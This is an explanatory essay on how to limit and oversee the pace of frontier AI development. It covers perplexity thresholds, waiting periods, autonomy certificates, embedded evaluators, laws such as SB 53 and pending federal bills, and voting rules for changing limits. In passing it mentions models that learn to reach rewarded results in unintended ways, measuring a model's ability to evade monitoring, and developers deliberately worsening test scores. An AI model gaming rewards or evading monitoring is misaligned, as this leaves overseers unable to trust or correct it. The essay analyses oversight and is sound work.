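The gate is still incomplete. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, notes that Pachocki specifies neither the limit nor the milestone, and that nobody is responsible for checking compliance. Pachocki forecasts that new capabilities will appear in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not propose that range as the first limit, and developers have not agreed on one. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how intelligent AI should become, which would change over time.

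### What the score leaves out

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company. He published its loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company could therefore know before the later stages of training that a model was close to a limit.

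But oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises three drawbacks that Kaplan sees in a limit based on loss. First, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI. The differences among OpenAI's models are larger.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
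|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was the more capable model by 12 points.

Second, a company can change the score by changing its mix of training data or the format of the test. In a comment on the proposal, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could easily make a model's perplexity worse while barely reducing its useful abilities. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thought perplexity was harder to game than most alternatives.

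Third, the limit could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. That is plausible because reinforcement learning rewards results, which a model can learn to get in ways its developers did not intend.

Even before reinforcement learning, a lower perplexity does not guarantee a more accurate model, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves. Suppose model A gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 nine times out of ten, but only 0.0001 the tenth time. Model B gives the correct token a probability of 0.51 eight times out of ten and 0.3 the other two times, when it gives a wrong token a higher probability. A picks the correct token more often (90 per cent of the time, against 80 for B), but its single confident mistake raises its log-perplexity to 1.02, compared with 0.78 for B.

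Davidmanheim raises the further problem that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and each model's negative log probabilities add up to 90. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second is within the range Pachocki flagged. A limit that didn't adjust for token count would restrict the second model's developer even though its model was no better.

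This problem is simple to solve when both models read the same text. The method in *the weighted perplexity benchmark tokenizer normalized* divides both totals by the same number of tokens, so both models here would score 0.90. OpenAI employees also replied to Davidmanheim that adjusting the scores would not be hard. The larger obstacle is that OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast each company's scores improve but not the scores themselves. A shared test would need text that neither company had trained on, and someone would have to keep it secret.

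Kaplan instead proposes combining measures of a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others. Pachocki had already written that limits should rest on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two companies' positions are closer than their exchange might suggest.

Several measures are harder to game than one, but they also give developers more to argue about. METR's estimates of research acceleration, one of Kaplan's measures, range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. That range helps us understand what is happening, but it is far too wide for a rule that depends on a single threshold.

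### A date or a milestone?

Both proposals slow the use of AI to build better AI, but they control different parts of the process.

| | Waiting period | Limit until a milestone |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | When a new model may help with research | How far developers may advance their models |
| What it leaves free | Research with older models | Research with permitted models, and reinforcement learning if the limit uses only loss |
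| How a company could evade it | Claim that a model is not at the frontier, or label capability research as safety work | Worsen the test score on purpose, or declare the milestone met too early |
| Who could verify it | An auditor with model fingerprints and records of use | A tester with secret texts, and an independent judge of the milestone |
| When it ends | On a fixed date | When people can monitor the models well enough |

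The waiting period is easier to enforce. An auditor can count 60 days without understanding how a model works, and a company that used the model on day 20 would clearly have broken the rule. This is the kind of simple rule Kydland and Prescott favoured. In Anthropic's trial, however, the company itself decides which models advance the frontier. Independent evaluators working inside the company could check that judgment.

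A fixed date arrives whether or not anyone has learned anything. If testers find a serious problem on day 59, the rule still allows the company to use the model on day 61. A milestone avoids this, but developers may never reach it. Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume and that this is unlikely to change soon. Developers would then be increasingly tempted to accept weak evidence, much as Anthropic found reasons to drop its promise to pause.

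A rule could require a company to wait at least 60 days and complete a fixed list of tests, with an independent evaluator deciding whether the model had passed. The company then couldn't rush the tests or simply let the 60 days pass. Such a rule still wouldn't limit how capable a model became, so anyone who thinks some capabilities are too dangerous to create would want a separate limit on capabilities.

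Neither proposal stops researchers from having better ideas. Stein-Perlman considers this the main flaw in limits on models, because companies would keep improving their methods and could advance very quickly once the limits ended. He would prefer a cap on computing power or, failing that, a delay before use.

### Competitors who agree to slow down

A company can adopt a waiting period on its own, but a common limit requires its competitors to agree. That raises a legal problem because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce.

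On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

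The suit's allegations are unproven and concern public statements. A joint document that set a numerical limit on new models would look much more like an agreement. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

Each company could instead adopt the same limit separately, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea. That might reduce the legal risk, although the subscribers' suit shows that some would remain. The limit would also be weaker, since any company could drop it as soon as a competitor did. A law would deal with both problems, because companies would be obeying the government and none could drop the limit on its own.

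An American law would not bind developers in China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the United States' lead over China. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

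This disagreement affects which kind of limit could last. A 60-day wait would use little of the American lead. A limit that held until someone invented better monitoring might outlast the lead. As China caught up, American companies would have more reason to declare that the milestone had been met.

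## Who should have the power to change the limits?

How firmly a limit binds depends on who may change it and what they have to do first. A gate is not binding if the director of the benefits office can rewrite it on the afternoon the agent fails it. The table compares five possible holders of the power to change limits under typical arrangements.

| Holder | Who can lift a limit | How fast | On what evidence | What a violator loses |
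|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation that uses the AI | A manager or director | The same day | Whatever the manager asks for | Perhaps a job, often nothing |
| AI company's board or trust | Directors or trustees | Days or weeks | The company's own reports | Reputation, and staff who leave in protest |
| Outside certifier | The certifier, at the developer's request | Weeks | The developer's case and private tests | The certificate, and customers who insist on one |
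| Regulator | Agency officials | Months to grant, a day to suspend | Filings, inspections and incident reports | The permit, plus fines |
| Legislature or treaty body | A majority of lawmakers, or the member states | Years | Hearings, expert advice and public opinion | Whatever the law provides; under a treaty, often little |

The holders near the top know the system best and gain most from loosening its limits. The director sees the agent's mistakes every week but is also under pressure to clear a backlog. Members of Congress don't face that pressure, but they have no way of knowing how the agent reads a landlord's letter. A company's board is further removed from sales targets than its managers are, but it depends on those managers for evidence and also wants the company to make money.

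### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose giving this power to an outside certifier, who would issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, given its model, prompts, tools and working environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent for private testing, along with an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent acts at one level of autonomy and no higher. The certifier would run its own tests, then either issue the certificate or ask the developer to improve the agent or the case. Certifiers could be government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR, or commercial firms.

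At stage 2 the benefits agent might hold a certificate for the approver level. Moving to stage 3 would require a new certificate, so a director under pressure would have to convince someone outside the office. A new tool or a new setting also invalidates the certificate, although the certifier could speed up the renewal after a minor change. If the supplier replaced the model every three months, no certificate would last longer than three months.

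A certificate records how autonomous an agent is, but somebody still has to decide how much autonomy is safe for rent claims. The level alone can be misleading. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent that can earn money by itself carries similar risks to one that needs a single click of approval. A certificate for the approver level does little to protect claimants if caseworkers approve everything.

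A developer who dislikes the verdict could also try another certifier, or sell the agent without a certificate if no law or customer requires one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a law that would require every frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder, the proposal includes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that a company couldn't pick the most lenient one.

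### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who sees only the finished model may arrive too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that some of the worst loss-of-control risks arise during that period. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which nobody can test by questioning the model. For example, the company's monitoring may not cover every use of the model.

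Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model's training, follow decisions about the model and talk to staff. Anthropic committed to using them in September 2026. Its first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. METR followed in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment, workspace and internal tools.

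Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, as it did in the October assessment. Another weak point is that Anthropic is paying Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company considers pooled or government funding better. Nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

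These evaluators improve the evidence, but they cannot change a limit or stop a release, so someone else has to act if they find that a company has broken its own rule. Anthropic also gives them access voluntarily and could end it. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) argues that Congress should require independent monitors at every such company. The White House has moved some way towards this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that companies that signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

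### A duty to explain

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets large developers change their own safety frameworks, but they must publish the new version and their justification within 30 days of a material change. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to send each update to the EU's AI Office. Neither requires companies to ask permission for a change. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

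California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 through civil penalties, according to TechBriefly (2025). The law caps them at $1 million per violation, which is little to a company with billions in revenue. It penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but not for weakening it, so a developer that expects to break its framework can revise it first.

A rule requiring developers to list every change to their commitments would also need to require them to keep old versions online. Zhu found that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that follows the wording of SB 53, lists the changes across four versions. Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from its portal, so readers could not check the list against them.

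Requiring notice 30 days before a change would do more than requiring an explanation up to 30 days after it. Anthropic would have had to publish the draft of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy by 25 January 2026, 16 days before it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold that the new version dropped. Outsiders could have asked about the connection while the old version still applied. The requirement should cover only changes that weaken a commitment, so that it doesn't delay improvements.

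### What Washington has done

The United States has no federal law that sets limits on frontier AI. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

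Under this system, officials can act within days, a speed not yet tested for any of the proposed laws. But they can loosen the system just as quickly, and a company cannot prepare for a test without knowing the pass mark. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Amodei had argued in June that the order should go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

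Three proposals in Congress would create a legal basis for the power to change the limits. Each would establish a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | No general requirement and no binding federal safety standards | Required before a model's release | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary could block a release |
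| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Growth in capabilities | No direct limit | No direct limit | The government could require limits |
| Status on 4 December 2026 | Revised bill without a Republican backer | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

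Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act, which had Republican sponsors and aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards. None of the current versions would override stronger state laws. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the SAFE AI Act a floor and not a ceiling. A floor is also a rule about how the limits can change, because states may tighten the federal limits but not loosen them.

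Only the SAFE AI Act addresses how fast capabilities grow. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to state and obey limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. The Center could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The draft leaves the growth limit to the Center, which could set a lenient one or none.

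Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks AI models can complete would double five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase. Congress may also take a long time to pass anything. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again.

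### Punishing risk or punishing broken promises

A regulator could penalise all risky development, or only companies that broke a promise to be careful. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares these approaches in a mathematical model of a short AI race.

Two developers compete for a large prize. In each round a developer either works safely, which costs something, or works unsafely, which costs nothing and is s times as fast. With probability p an unsafe winner has a disaster and loses all its gains. If the prize is large enough to outweigh the other costs and benefits, two conditions matter:

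- Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if s(1 − p) < 1, so p must be above 1 − 1/s.
- Developers choose safety without enforcement only if 3s(1 − p) < 1, so p must be above 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 arises because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival, while two safe or two unsafe developers each get half.

With s = 1.5, the value in most of the paper's examples, both developers gain from taking risks when p is below 33 per cent, and both choose safety unprompted when it is above 78 per cent. Enforcement is needed only between these values, where they would be better off if both were safe but each is tempted to race ahead.

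Han and colleagues then calculated which strategies would prevail among 100 developers who tend to copy the most successful. Punishment slowed a developer down. When it was harsh and placed little burden on the punisher, punishing everyone who took risks also suppressed risk-taking in the low range, where it was beneficial. When it placed a heavy burden on the punisher, unsafe work stayed common in much of the middle range.

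Voluntary commitments did better. Before the race, two developers could both promise to be safe, and only one who broke the promise could be punished. In the low range, developers mostly declined to promise and took their risks openly. In the lower part of the middle range, the winning strategy was to promise, keep the promise and punish cheats. Developers who followed it worked unsafely against any rival who refused to promise, so refusing brought no advantage. Results were similar when an outside institution punished cheats. Cheats survived in some cases where punishment was inefficient.

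The model's most serious limitation for frontier AI is that it defines a disaster as harming only the unsafe developer. If each disaster also did outsiders nine times as much harm as the prize was worth, the level of risk above which safety is better for everyone would fall from 33 per cent to (1 − 1/1.5)/10, or about 3 per cent. Developers who considered only their own losses would still take risks far above that level.

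Developers in the model also learn by copying whoever has done well over many races, which doesn't help against a disaster that happens once and can't be reversed. The model also assumes that every cheat is caught. Han and colleagues have no data from real companies, so their result is mainly a warning that blanket penalties can backfire when nobody knows the true risk.

California's SB 53 partly resembles the scheme in the model, because it penalises a company for breaking a framework the company wrote itself. But unlike developers in the model, companies under SB 53 can rewrite their promises halfway through the race.

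### Rules for changing the rules

An agent's authority can expire unless someone renews it. Its supporters must then make their case again, rather than an auditor with doubts having to persuade the office to remove it. However, renewal easily becomes a formality when letting the authority lapse would cause chaos.

Requiring a supermajority makes it harder to loosen the limits, but it also blocks more safe promotions. Suppose a panel of five votes on promotions, and each member independently supports an unsafe promotion 30 per cent of the time and a safe one 80 per cent of the time. Requiring four votes instead of three lowers the chance of approving an unsafe promotion from about 16 per cent to 3 per cent, and the chance of approving a safe one from about 94 per cent to 74 per cent.

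| Votes needed | Unsafe promotions approved | Safe promotions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 26% |

The stricter rule is worthwhile if approving an unsafe promotion does much more harm than rejecting a safe one. Its advantage shrinks if the members tend to make the same mistakes, as they would if all five relied on the same report from the supplier.

A treaty can let a supermajority of its members change limits quickly. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, two-thirds of the voting members can adjust the timetable for chemicals the treaty already covers. The change normally binds every member six months after formal notification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty could let its members tighten an existing limit in the same way, without negotiating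 a new treaty each time.

Emergency powers to tighten limits should also differ from those to loosen them. An official who sees an agent doing harm needs to be able to stop it within hours, but a manager who wants to skip a gate because of a backlog seldom needs to act that fast. An emergency order to tighten limits should expire after a few weeks unless an independent body confirms it, which would also discourage officials from using such orders to settle grudges. An emergency order to loosen limits could require that body's consent before taking effect.

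### Two rules for the benefits office

Suppose the agent is at stage 3, deciding 500 claims a day, and the office adopts an expiring grant. The agent's authority to decide small claims alone then lasts 12 months. If an outside panel does not renew that authority, the agent returns to stage 2.

If auditors check one decision in four, a year without a serious error would support a serious-error rate below about one in 15,200 decisions. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, the newest model's record would support only one in 3,800, so the grant should expire when the model changes as well as on a fixed date. The office also has to keep the 14 caseworkers it would need at stage 2, because the panel can't realistically refuse to renew the grant without them.

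The other rule is that limits should be quick to tighten and slow to loosen. Any senior auditor may return the agent to stage 2 the same day, while a promotion requires 90 days' notice and the panel's approval. Suppose a sound agent gets 1 per cent of claims wrong and a faulty one 10 per cent. At $200 per mistake, a sound agent's errors cost $1,000 a day and a faulty agent's cost $10,000. Checking every claim costs $2,500 a day. If caseworkers catch every mistake, the auditor should return the agent to stage 2 once the chance of a fault exceeds one in six. If they catch only three in five, the chance has to exceed about 35 per cent, which is still well short of certainty.

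The rule's 90-day wait before restoring authority may make an auditor hesitate to raise the alarm. After a false alarm, each extra day at stage 2 wastes $1,500 even if caseworkers catch every mistake, so the full wait would waste $135,000. The office could let the panel restore the agent's previous authority within two weeks if an investigation clears the agent, which would cut the loss to at most $21,000. Authority that the agent has never held would still require the full 90 days.

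### The case against locking rules in

Early rules are often wrong, and their mistakes last longer when the rules are hard to change. California kept its disengagement count for driverless cars for years before dropping it as uninformative. If changing that rule had required a supermajority, it might still be in force. Writing today's AI tests into a statute would create a similar problem, because models might pass or outgrow them before the law took effect.

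Waiting for better knowledge also has a drawback. Han and colleagues cite David Collingridge's 1980 observation that people cannot predict a technology's effects until it is widely used, by which time it is hard to control. This supports making early limits easy to revise and having someone in place who can impose limits before everyone depends on the system.

The people with the power to change the limits may come to serve the companies they oversee. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after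 a safety backlash*). If Congress had passed the draft and made it hard to amend, it could have blocked a stronger version for years.

Companies know things that lawmakers need to know, and the same company had called in June for mandatory testing. The sensible response is to let companies give evidence but not set the standard. In a letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asks for this division, with government setting binding safety standards and Congress requiring independent audits.

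These objections are much stronger against entrenching numbers than against entrenching procedures. A limit of 4 per cent on the benefits agent's correction rate may turn out to be too high or too low, and a panel with new evidence should be able to change it within months. The rule that the agent may not choose its own auditors is far less likely to need changing. A legislature could reasonably make that rule hard to repeal, leave the 4 per cent limit to the panel, and let managers acting alone reduce the agent's authority but not expand it.
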